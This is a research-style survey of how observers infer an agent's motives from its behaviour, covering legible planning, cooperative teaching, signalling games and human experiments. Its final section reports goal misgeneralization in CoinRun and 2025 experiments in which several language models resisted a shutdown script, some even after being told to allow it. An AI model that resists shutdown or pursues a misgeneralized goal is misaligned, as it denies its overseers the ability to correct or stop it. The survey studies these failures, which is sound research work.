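Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, extend the idea beyond movement through space to Markov decision processes. They add a set of types, such as possible goals, and a function that gives the belief the observer is assumed to hold after any history of states and actions. The agent's reward can then depend on that belief. To make the agent legible, a designer can penalise the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal.

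One of their agents stacks letter blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS. The efficient first step for either word is to unstack the S. To spell ARMS as legibly as possible, the agent instead starts by putting the R on the A, after which RAMS would take more work to finish than ARMS.

The same framework can limit exaggeration without a fixed cap on how inefficient the agent's actions can be. The designer adds a type that acts at random and penalises the agent whenever the observer starts to believe the agent is of this type. In a maze where the agent had made a wide detour to show which goal it wanted, this penalty made the detour smaller.

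A type can also represent an ability. In a variant of the block example, the observer doesn't know whether the agent can handle an oddly shaped block, so the agent picks it up and puts it down again to show that it can. A similar display would help the observer of the losing chess player, who was unsure of the player's skill as well as her motive.

Planning actions with an observer in mind is computationally hard because the agent has to track the observer's beliefs as well as its own position. Miura and Zilberstein prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the observer uses Bayes' rule, so an efficient exact method for large problems is unlikely to exist.

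Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, use a version that needs less computation, in which the observer ignores everything before the current step. The reward for action a in state x is P(rₙ | x, a), the probability of the true objective rₙ given only that state and action. For the careful robot, this is 0.997 for the plain route and 0.43 for each of the other two. They then write that with equal priors the reward simplifies to P(x, a | rₙ), the probability of the action under the true objective. Taken literally, this formula removes the comparison with rival objectives. The careful robot would get 0.71 for the window route and 0.26 for the plain one, so it would choose the window route, which hides its motive.

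They tested legible leaders in simulated teams of two programs. In one game, only the leader knew the order in which the team should collect six food items. The follower had to infer the order from the leader's movements, and neither could pick up an item alone. Across seven grid sizes, teams with a legible leader did as well as or better than teams with an efficient one. The follower inferred the next item by Bayes' rule, so it closely resembled the observer the leader was planning for, but human followers may not resemble that observer as closely.

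### Arbitrary policies and single actions

Dragan and colleagues assumed that the agent is heading for a place. Many motives have no destination. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, describe a method for agents with any kind of policy, which *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) had already tested. It adds a bonus for clarity to each action's long-run value:

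Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α log P(π* | s, a),

where P(π* | s, a) is the probability that the observer gives to the agent's true policy after seeing the action, and α sets how much clarity is worth. For the careful robot, the bonus is −0.85α for the window route and almost 0 for the plain one. It gives up the minute once α is above about 1.2.

Persiani and Hellström trained agents to walk through tunnels with coloured floors. Each agent earned reward on cells of one colour, and all of them had to avoid obstacles. The legible agents learned to keep off the other colours:

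| α | Reward collected on own colour | Reward collected on other colours | Tunnels completed | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 96% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% | 0.51 |

Most of the gain in legibility came by α = 1. Raising α from 1 to 5 added only 0.03 to the score, while the failure rate rose from 5% to 13%. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* reports that with very strong regularisation, the agent avoids other policies so much that it abandons its own. The observer in these tests was a simple model that considered exactly the policies available to the agent and initially treated them as equally likely, so the scores apply to an observer who already knows every possible motive.

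A robot that works with a person often can't plan a whole path in advance, because it doesn't know what the person will do next. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, score single actions instead. Their robot arm helps people with motor impairments who steer it with a joystick. The arm has no goal of its own. It infers which object the user wants and tries to show what it has inferred, so that the user can let go of the joystick or correct it. The legibility of an action a is

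L(a) = log π(a | s, θ*) − log max π(a | s, θ), where the maximum is over every goal θ other than the inferred goal θ*.

The arm then picks the action with the highest λL(a) + Q(a), where λ is the weight on clarity and Q(a) measures how near the action brings the arm to the inferred goal.

If the delivery robot used this rule, with Q as its utility in minutes, L would be 5.7 for the plain route and −0.3 for the window route. The robot would take the plain route if λ were above 1/6. The log ratio has no upper limit and doesn't depend on how much the observer already knows, so the robot would keep spending an extra minute per trip long after the manager was convinced. The arm can't exaggerate without limit, because it considers only directions within a cone around the efficient one. Liu and colleagues also give the user more control whenever the arm's estimate of the goal is uncertain, so that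 a weak guess doesn't produce an exaggerated movement.

All of these scores depend on what the observer can see. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out that earlier algorithms implicitly assumed an all-seeing observer, while real people watch from one place. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend Miura and Zilberstein's framework to observers who see only some of what happens. Their agent knows exactly what the observer has seen, and can choose a path because the observer will be able to see it. A delivery robot with this knowledge wouldn't use a minute on the plain route while the manager was at lunch, because the manager wouldn't see it. The agent's goal can also change on the way.

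### Teaching a robot what to want for you

In the models so far, the designer decides how much clarity is worth. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), its worth depends on what the observer will do with the information. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state and on both players' actions. Only the human knows the parameter θ, which specifies what the human wants. The robot starts with a prior over θ and watches what the human does.

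The robot shares the human's reward without copying the human's desires. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee rather than to want coffee itself. The reward contains no term for teaching, but the human still has a reason to teach, because the robot's later usefulness depends on what it learns.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

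A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5. Suppose the robot initially considers every θ equally likely and treats what it sees as expert behaviour. After seeing the human make two paperclips, it infers that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. It expects 90 paperclips to be worth 67.5 and the mixed batch 50, so it makes paperclips.

If θ is actually 0.52, that is a mistake. The human gets a total of 2 × 0.52 + 90 × 0.52 ≈ 47.8. Making one of each would have given the human 0.04 less in the first round, but the robot would then have inferred that θ is exactly 0.5, since only a human who values the two equally has no reason to prefer a matching pair. It would have made the mixed batch, bringing the total to 1 + 50 = 51. The human does better by making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

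The lesson works even though it leaves the robot with a slightly false belief. A robot that knew the human was teaching would infer a range around 0.5 and make the same batch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as an expert would alone is not always part of the best joint plan, and that the human may do better by demonstrating something else even when the robot expects expert behaviour. In their navigation task with two areas of high reward, the robot learns more from a path that visits both areas than from the expert's path, which goes to the best area and teaches the robot little besides its location.

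The loss in their theorem can be small. In the office example, teaching raises the average total by only about 0.27, from 69, when every θ is equally likely. The human seldom needs to teach, because most values of θ are far enough from 0.5 that choosing two identical items gives the right message.

They also prove that the best joint plan can depend only on the present state and the robot's current belief about θ. This turns the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker with hidden information, which is still hard but much easier than the general two-player problem. But the proof assumes that the human and robot agree on their policies before the human learns θ. Without that agreement, each may follow a sensible policy and still misread the other.

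### The shortest sufficient lesson

Machine teaching is the problem of choosing the smallest set of examples from which a learner will reach the right answer. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) applies it to choosing demonstrations that teach a reward of the form w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists known features of a state and w gives their unknown weights.

A teacher who acts optimally can't pin down the exact weights, because infinitely many fit the same policy. Brown and Niekum therefore ask only that the learner end up with a good policy. Let μ_π be the expected discounted amount of each feature that policy π collects. If w* is the teacher's true weights, and π* and π̂ are the best policies under the true and the inferred weights, then the loss is

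w*·(μ_π* − μ_π̂),

and the teacher looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that keeps this below a chosen limit.

When the teacher demonstrates a choice of action a over action b in state s, the weights w must satisfy w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0, where μ(s, a) is the expected amount of each feature after taking a in s and then following the teacher's policy. Each inequality rules out half of the space of possible weights. The weights that satisfy the inequalities for every state form the behavioural equivalence class, the set of all weights that make the teacher's policy optimal.

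Some demonstrations rule out many more possible rewards than others. In a grid of six white and grey cells, a path from one starting cell leaves open the possibility that both colours are equally bad. A path from the top right corner shows the agent taking a detour to avoid the grey cell, and that path alone supplies every inequality that the whole policy would. Finding the fewest demonstrations that together supply all the inequalities is a version of the set-cover problem. Brown and Niekum use a greedy method that efficiently finds a small set of demonstrations, though not always the smallest.

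Cakmak and Lopes had earlier chosen demonstrations that shrink the volume of reward weights still consistent with what the teacher has shown. Brown and Niekum show that this method can stop too early. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the weights must satisfy an equation. With two unknown weights, the remaining candidates lie on a line, which has no area, so the method stops even though infinitely many candidates remain.

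For the delivery robot, the shortest lesson is a single trip past the window. If the robot is perfectly rational, that trip implies both inequalities from the opening example, 0.1C + v ≥ 3 and v ≥ −1, and no other optimal trip in the same building adds anything. The robot could still be either the careful one or the view-loving one. By Brown and Niekum's standard the lesson is complete, because a learner with either motive would drive the same way. But it doesn't help a manager who wants to know which robot to trust with glassware. The plain route would help, but a teacher who may demonstrate only optimal behaviour can't show it.

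Standard IRL algorithms treat demonstrations as ordinary samples of behaviour. A learner who knows that a teacher chose them can infer more from them. For example, if the teacher never shows a path near a grey cell, the learner may infer that such a path would have added no information. Brown and Niekum propose an algorithm that uses this reasoning, and report that it learns more efficiently from informative demonstrations than a standard Bayesian method.

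### Observers who suspect a pose

Teachers and learners want the same thing, but a robot that likes views and hopes to carry glassware wants something different from its manager. It can take the plain route too. Miura and Zilberstein describe an agent that heads towards Y so that an observer won't guess it wants X. An observer who knows the agent is trying to mislead may infer from the same movement that it wants X.

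Economists study actions chosen to reveal something about the agent as signalling games, in which the observer asks who would gain by sending a signal. The standard example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. Employers can't see ability directly, but if able workers find education easier than others do, a degree can show their ability even if they learned nothing useful.

Suppose the manager will give a robot a job that it values at B minutes if the robot seems careful. The signal is one trip by the plain route, which costs the careful robot 1 minute and the view-loving robot 7:

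| Value of the job | Careful robot | View-loving robot | What a plain trip shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | Not worth signalling | Not worth signalling | Neither robot makes one on purpose |
| Between 1 and 7 minutes | Takes the plain route | Takes the window route | The robot is careful |
| More than 7 minutes | Takes the plain route | Takes the plain route too | Nothing |

In the middle row, the signal separates the two motives because the view-loving robot would lose more by imitating the careful robot than it would gain from the job. In the last row, a literal observer would still be 99.7% sure after every plain trip, and would be wrong about every view-loving robot. If the job is worth 10 minutes, the manager could require two plain trips, so that the careful robot would lose 2 minutes and the view-loving robot 14.

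As in Bayes' rule for the literal observer, the difference between the two robots matters, so a signal that requires a large sacrifice is useless if the sacrifice is the same for both. Statements that require no sacrifice can't separate the robots either, because both would claim to be careful. In the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such a statement would be enough, since neither player gains by deceiving the other.

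Signalling games often have more than one stable outcome. If the manager treats plain trips as meaningless, the careful robot has no reason to make them, so the manager never sees evidence that would change its mind. A signal therefore works only if the observer already understands it and sending it is worthwhile for a careful robot but not for others.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole apply this reasoning to good deeds in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). In their model, people differ in how much they care about a cause and in how much they care about money, and they want others to think them generous. Suppose everyone cares equally about their image. If a good deed brings a payment y, the amount that someone does reveals only the sum

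v_a + y × v_y,

where v_a is how much the person values the cause and v_y is how much they value money. When both vary independently along bell curves, with variances σ_a² and σ_y², an observer who sees someone do unusually much should credit generosity with a share

σ_a² / (σ_a² + y²σ_y²)

of the difference in that sum. If the two variances are equal, the share is 1 when there is no payment, 1/2 when y = 1 and 1/5 when y = 2.

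Paying people for a good deed adds another motive that could explain it. A paid blood donor may simply need the money, so donating becomes a weaker sign of generosity. Payment attracts people who want the money, but total donations can still fall if the loss of image outweighs it. Publicity can have a similar effect when people differ in how much they want to be admired, because observers begin to suspect that donors are giving to impress others.

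The manager could make the same mistake with the robots by offering a bonus worth 8 minutes for every plain trip. The plain route would then be the best choice for both robots, so the manager could no longer tell them apart by their trips.

### Motives that no action can show

An agent can reveal its motive only if it gives up less by taking some action than an agent with a rival motive would. If the plain route is closed, both delivery robots have two routes left, and for each robot the window route is exactly 3 minutes better than the short one. A Boltzmann-rational robot of either type then takes the window route 95% of the time. Every action has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the careful robot has no way to show that it is careful. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) make the same point about plans in general: task constraints can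 make it impossible to produce one that is legible enough.

Potential shaping leads to this result in every fixed environment. In the two-room world, no action can show a literal observer whether the agent wants to be in B or enjoys getting there. A suspicious observer can't tell either, because any sacrifice is an equal loss to both kinds of agent, so either could imitate the other. A sacrifice could distinguish them only if they valued the observer's response differently.

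The agent and the observer could get around this by agreeing on a code. Room B has two actions that do the same thing, and the agent could use one to mean "I want to be here". But the observer would then have to rely on the agent's honesty, as with a spoken answer, because either type of agent could send the message without losing any reward.

An action chosen to reveal an agent's motives also cannot rule out a reversed agent, which has the opposite reward and chooses in the opposite way. The reversed agent takes the plain route exactly when the careful robot would, even when the careful robot is choosing its route to reveal its motives.

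## Experiments on whether such signals work

The models in the previous section calculate what an ideal observer would infer from a signal. Real observers may miss a signal or read too much into it, so researchers have tested signals on people as well as on programs.

### Robots that show which object they are reaching for

A legible robot gives up some efficiency for clarity, so a good test measures both. In a 2015 study by Dragan and colleagues, people coordinated more smoothly with a robot arm when its movements were legible than when they were merely predictable.

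Liu and colleagues tested the joystick-controlled arm described earlier, which tries to show people which object it has inferred they want. They began with a simulation and 20 participants. Each participant steered a disc across a screen towards one of two targets, which lay in almost the same direction from the start. The program's help was either purely efficient or put a medium or high weight on clarity. Halfway through each trial the program paused, and participants said whether it had understood them and which target it had inferred:

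| Type of help | Said the program understood them | Named the inferred target correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 38% | 54% |
| Medium clarity (λ = 5) | 96% | 96% |
| High clarity (λ = 10) | 99% | 99% |

With two targets, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so participants learned almost nothing from the efficient movement. Medium clarity provided nearly all the benefit. Some participants found the high setting too assertive, and on average participants rated it no better to work with than the medium one.

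Another 15 people then used a real arm to reach one of two small boxes, 8 cm apart. Legible movement increased the average time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds, or 12%, and reduced how much people used the joystick by 27%. That is probably worthwhile for someone who finds a joystick tiring. Liu and colleagues didn't stop the real arm halfway to ask questions, partly for safety, so the accuracy figures come only from the simulation.

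Legible movement should also help people notice when the arm has misunderstood them. This experiment provides little evidence that it does, because participants thought the program had understood in nearly every legible trial. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test cases in which the arm is confident but wrong. A clear, forceful movement towards the wrong object might be harder for the user to override than a vague one.

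The time a signal takes can matter more when the target is moving. In a simulated foraging game by Faria and colleagues, a program following a legible leader identified the next food item sooner than one following an efficient leader, by about half a step to one step on small grids and roughly 8 to 17 steps on large ones. On the smallest grid, the difference could be due to chance. In another of their games, two hunters chased seven prey. On a 10 × 10 grid, hunters with a legible leader caught all the prey in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for hunters with an efficient leader, but on larger grids they were no faster. Faria and colleagues suggest that an efficient leader makes up for being harder to read by heading straight for the prey, which gives them less time to cluster together.

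### Choosing which examples people see

A robot can also communicate its motive without changing its behaviour, through the choice of situations in which people watch it. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) tried this with a simulated self-driving car. The car's reward was a weighted sum of five features, including distance from other cars, acceleration and progress towards its goal. On an empty road, an aggressive car and a cautious one drive the same way. When a car has to change lanes near another car, it may speed up and merge in front or slow down and merge behind, and its choice reveals more about its priorities.

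Huang and colleagues' program used a model of how a viewer infers the car's reward to choose the examples that would make the true reward most probable to that viewer. One example is enough for a viewer who reasons perfectly, because among 21,216 possible traffic situations the program found one in which every other candidate reward would have led to an at least slightly different path. But people can't see such small differences, so the researchers also tried five models of less exact viewers, such as one who rules out a reward only if the path it leads to looks clearly different from the path on the screen.

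After watching the examples, participants chose which of four paths best matched the car's driving style in each of six new traffic situations and rated their confidence in each choice. The rating was added to their score if they were right and subtracted if they were wrong. The analysis covered 161 people who passed an attention check.

The best of the five inexact models led to significantly higher scores than the single perfect example (p = 0.025). This p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers picked the best model after seeing the results, and most of the others did little better than the single example. Showing more examples didn't by itself improve people's scores.

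Huang and colleagues then compared the best model's examples with eight situations that the car might have happened to encounter. The 28 people who saw these random situations scored lower on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.23).

This happened because some accurate examples misled people. Participants who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to conclude that it always merged in front. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who hadn't seen any merging. An ideal observer would have learned something from every example, but these participants seem to have learned a rule about what the car does instead of a trade-off that could lead to either manoeuvre.

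The researchers therefore changed the program so that it also included an example of each kind of manoeuvre. In a new group, people who saw these examples scored significantly higher than those who had seen the random situations (p = 0.049). Random situations that covered every manoeuvre didn't significantly improve scores (p = 0.159). This is only weak evidence that both parts of the method are necessary, because the first result is only just significant, before any correction for the number of comparisons, and the people who saw the plain random situations had taken part in an earlier round. It seems safe to conclude, though, that an example that would inform an algorithm can mislead a person if it shows only one side of a trade-off.

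### Showing a task instead of doing it

People change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 60 people to move around a grid with three possible goals. Half only had to reach the correct goal. The other half had to show a partner which goal was correct, and their pay depended on how well the partner did.

One goal lay above another on the right-hand side of the grid. Someone who went right and then up to reach the upper goal would at first seem to be heading for the lower one, so going up and then right was clearer. For the two goals where the researchers expected a difference, participants who were showing took the clearer route on an average of 1.8 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing the task. They did this even though reaching the goal would reveal which one they were heading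 for anyway.

In a second experiment, with 58 people in the analysis, participants crossed coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours could either be safe or make them lose 2 points per step, which gave eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were just doing the task usually took an efficient path to the goal. Those who were showing it went out of their way to visit several safe colours, and sometimes walked back and forth between them. On average, they returned to already visited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the other group.

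The two groups won about the same number of points. Detours across safe tiles took time but didn't lower anyone's score. The experiment therefore shows that people will send a signal when it only takes extra time, but not how much they would give up to send one.

Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm that did not account for teaching. The rewards it inferred were closer to the true ones when the paths came from people who were showing the task. So a literal observer can benefit from teaching without knowing that anyone is teaching, as the robot did in the paperclip example.

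*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) found that human observers benefited too. New participants saw the tile paths and judged which colours were safe. Their odds of judging correctly were about 1.5 times higher when the person on the grid had been showing the task. For example, observers who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 82% of the time.

In a new experiment with 80 people, signalling meant losing points. Players lost one point for every step and 10 for each red tile, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next tile. Strong jumpers worked three times out of four, and weak ones once in four. Half the participants had to show a partner which kind they had, and would win or lose 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

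Jumping over a red tile is a good way to show that a jumper is strong. A strong jumper loses an average of 2.5 points in penalties per attempt and a weak one loses 7.5, so few people would try it with a weak jumper. Participants who were showing how strong the jumper was jumped more often, and more of their jumps were risky. Even a failed jump can be informative, because an observer can infer that the player expected it to work. In simulations, demonstrators took these extra risks only if they expected observers to reason about their intentions, not if they expected observers merely to count how often jumps succeeded.

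Another 320 people watched these games and judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak. The odds of a correct answer were more than twice as high when they watched someone who was showing. This experiment tests the same idea on different people and a different task, so it is a more valuable replication than another analysis of the coloured tiles. But it concerns how the world works, so only the tile experiments test whether observers can tell what someone wants.

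### Telling observers that someone is teaching

Ho and colleagues also told some observers, but not others, that the person on the grid was trying to communicate. They did this both for paths by people who had been demonstrating the task and for paths by people who hadn't.

For the coloured tiles, telling observers this multiplied their odds of a correct judgement by only about 1.14. It raised their confidence about as much as watching a better demonstration did, although the better demonstration improved accuracy considerably more. For the jumpers, it had no detectable effect on accuracy or confidence. Ho and colleagues suggest that this task may have left little room for interpretation, since it had only two possible answers.

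These results are encouraging for a robot whose observers don't know it is signalling, because most of the benefit came from the path itself, which made sense even to someone who assumed that the player was only pursuing a goal. For example, a visit to an orange tile is evidence that orange is safe, whether or not the player meant it as a signal.

Observers learn little from some actions unless they know the actions are demonstrations. In a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman, which Ho and colleagues reanalyse, an adult tidied away objects in front of children, and a wooden block landed on some paperclips, which stuck to it. With some children, the adult first said "Look, watch this". With others, the adult deliberately placed the block there without speaking. With the rest, the adult seemed to drop it and said "Oops!".

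The children then played with similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds who had heard "Look, watch this" explored the blocks more, and tried more often to pick up paperclips with them, than those in the other two groups. Those two groups didn't detectably differ, so it didn't seem to matter whether the adult had put the block there deliberately or dropped it. Three-year-olds didn't show this pattern.

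In Ho and colleagues' model, a child who thinks the adult is only tidying up has no good explanation for why the adult puts a block on the paperclips, and so treats the action as noise. If the adult is demonstrating something, the action has a purpose, which is probably to show what happens next. The researchers fitted this explanation to results they already had, so it is less convincing than a successful prediction. But it helps explain why telling observers about a signal could matter so much more here than on the grid, since putting a block on paperclips isn't an efficient way to do anything other than demonstrate.

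### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

An observer who knows that people sometimes teach may mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether this mistake is worse than interpreting a teacher literally.

In one example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and watches a person to find out whether walking on the grass is too. If the grass is allowed, someone just walking uses it half the time, while someone teaching the robot always uses it, to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both use the pavement.

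Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees the person on the pavement. A literal observer lowers the probability to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3. A pedagogic observer lowers it to 0, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was just walking and happened to choose the pavement, the pedagogic observer is certain of something that may be false. A literal observer who watches a teacher makes a milder mistake, leaning towards the right answer with less confidence than the evidence justifies.

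One way to compare these mistakes is to take the average squared difference between the robot's probability and the truth, which is 1 if the grass is allowed and 0 if it isn't:

| What the person is doing | Observer | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.06 |
| Just walking | Literal | 0.17 |
| Just walking | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove from the definitions that the order is the same in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, although neighbouring rows can tie. A pedagogic observer makes the best possible use of a teacher's behaviour, so it does at least as well as a literal observer when the person is teaching. A teacher adapts to the literal observer, so a literal observer does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching. A literal observer makes the best possible use of ordinary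 behaviour, so it does at least as well as a pedagogic observer when the person isn't teaching.

In the grass example, the pedagogic observer has the smaller error overall if more than 60% of people are teaching, so the theorem doesn't imply that robots should always be literal. The better assumption depends on how many people teach and whether they teach in the way the observer expects.

Milli and Dragan tested the literal and pedagogic observers on the coloured-tile paths from *Showing versus Doing*. They gave both observers the behavioural models that had matched those paths best, and checked how often each picked the right reward function out of eight. As the theorem predicts, interpreting ordinary behaviour as teaching led to significantly lower accuracy than interpreting teaching literally. The pedagogic observer also did slightly worse than the literal one when people were trying to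 teach. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the pedagogic observer should have had a clear advantage here, as it did in simulations with ideal teachers.

Part of the explanation is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people in the showing group, who were supposed to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest just did the task, the pedagogic observer's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal observer's hardly changed. But at 90% the pedagogic observer would still have beaten the literal one. The real participants must also have departed from the model in other, unidentified ways that lowered the pedagogic observer's accuracy more.

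Milli and Dragan found that a more accurate model of the teacher didn't improve the pedagogic observer's inferences. The model mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour, and it predicted people's actions much better than a model of either alone.

They show with a small example that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring motives. Suppose there are two motives. The first usually leads to action 1 and the second usually to action 3, but both sometimes lead to action 2. A model can score well on prediction by getting the frequencies of actions 1 and 3 right. That hardly helps with inference, because each of those actions identifies the motive anyway. Only the probabilities of action 2 matter, and a model that predicts worse overall can estimate those more accurately.

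In their example, though, the model that predicts better infers the motive less accurately only because the observer starts with even odds between the motives, when the second is twice as common. The worse predictor happens to correct for this. With the right starting odds, the better predictor would also infer better. The example is still a warning, since observers seldom know how common each motive is.

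The evidence for literal observers comes from one group of participants in one small grid world, the same people whose paths Ho and colleagues showed to human observers. A better model of how people teach could reverse the result. Without such a model, a literal observer seems the safer choice when it is unclear whether anyone is teaching. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do more good by making robots easier to teach than by making the way robots interpret people more sophisticated.

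### Signals from people who want to look good

In the experiments on robots and teaching, the agent had no reason to mislead the observer. People who do good deeds in public may also want admiration, and an observer who suspects this has to decide how much credit they deserve.

In *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009), Ariely, Bracha and Meier had people press keys to earn donations for a charity. Some worked in private and others knew they would have to tell the group about their effort. Some also earned money for themselves. Without pay, people worked harder when others would find out. Pay increased effort much more in private than in public.

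This fits Bénabou and Tirole's model, in which pay makes a visible good deed a weaker sign of generosity. In private, pay can't hurt a person's image, so it only adds a reason to work. But the experiment measured how hard people worked, not what observers concluded about them. Participants may have overestimated how suspicious observers were.

*Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) also measured observers' reactions. In one experiment, participants could help another person at a cost to themselves, and could choose whether to find out the exact cost before deciding. A second player then decided how much money to entrust to them. Participants more often helped without checking the cost when the second player would learn whether they had checked.

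Observers trusted people who helped without checking the cost more than people who checked first. This trust was justified, because those who hadn't checked also returned more of the money they were entrusted with. Both groups had helped, so observers had to judge them by whether they had checked. Not checking is riskier for someone who would help only at a low cost, since they may have to pay more than they wanted to. A selfish person could still help without checking if the reward for being trusted were large enough, just as a robot that prefers the scenic route would take the plain one for a sufficiently valuable job.

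## Case studies of trained AI systems

Developers know which reward they used to train an AI system, but not what the system learned to pursue. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, the reward can't favour one over the other. When the system later does something unexpected, its developers have to infer its motive from its behaviour, like any other observer.

### The coin at the end of the level

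The best-known example comes from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cross levels full of enemies and obstacles. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent trying to get the coin would have behaved just like one trying to reach the end.

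The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

Counting coins alone would have hidden the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time. But the coin is often on the way to the end of the level, and a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

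Langosco and colleagues connect their result to what Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, the kind of ambiguity that a new environment can resolve. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the end of the level. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin instead, the agent became much more likely to go to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

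After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent's behaviour still fitted more than one motive. It might have been trying to move right, or to reach the wall next to where the coin used to be. The researchers therefore made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which supports the first explanation.

The agent had two parts, a critic that estimated how valuable each situation was and an actor that chose the moves. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. The actor learned from the critic during training but didn't use its estimates to choose moves. An observer who took those estimates for the agent's goal would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall. This result suggests that observers should check any internal candidate for a reward,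 such as a chess program's scoring function, against the agent's behaviour.

In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The agent itself, rather than an observer, seems to have treated the keys as an end instead of a means.

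It is also possible that such an agent has no goal and is only repeating a habit. Langosco and colleagues test for this by comparing how well two kinds of explanation predict the behaviour, one in which the agent pursues some reward and one in which it follows a mechanical rule. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability that a policy that kept going to the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a policy that got stuck when they changed its starting point. They acknowledge that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

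### Why some models resisted shutdown

People give language models their tasks in words, so a model may act on a goal it acquired in training, a goal from its instructions, or a misreading of those instructions. A dispute about shutdown is over which of these happened.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. A model fetched each new problem by running a command. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of runs.

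Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when Palisade added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. These models date from 2025, so the rates don't describe current systems.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a stricter standard that counted the model as complying only if it ran the command immediately, without looking around first. Across 1,000 runs in each condition, the model complied 7% of the time with no advance instruction about shutdown and 84% of the time when warned beforehand that it should allow one. When the team made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, the model complied every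 time, even when it was also told that a newer model would replace it.

The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini across 500 runs. Palisade's own clarifications worked less well when the DeepMind team tried them, so the exact words mattered a lot. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

There are three main explanations for the original resistance. The models may not have understood which instruction came first. They may have seen shutdown as an obstacle to the maths task. Or they may have wanted to keep running for its own sake. These explanations predict different results in some tests:

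| Test | Unclear instructions | Means to the assigned task | Drive to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that shutdown takes priority | Resistance stops | Resistance stops if the model ranks this instruction above the task | Resistance continues if the drive is strong enough |
| Request shutdown after the task is finished | No resistance | No resistance | Resistance |
| Tell the model that it will be wiped and replaced | No change | No change | More resistance |
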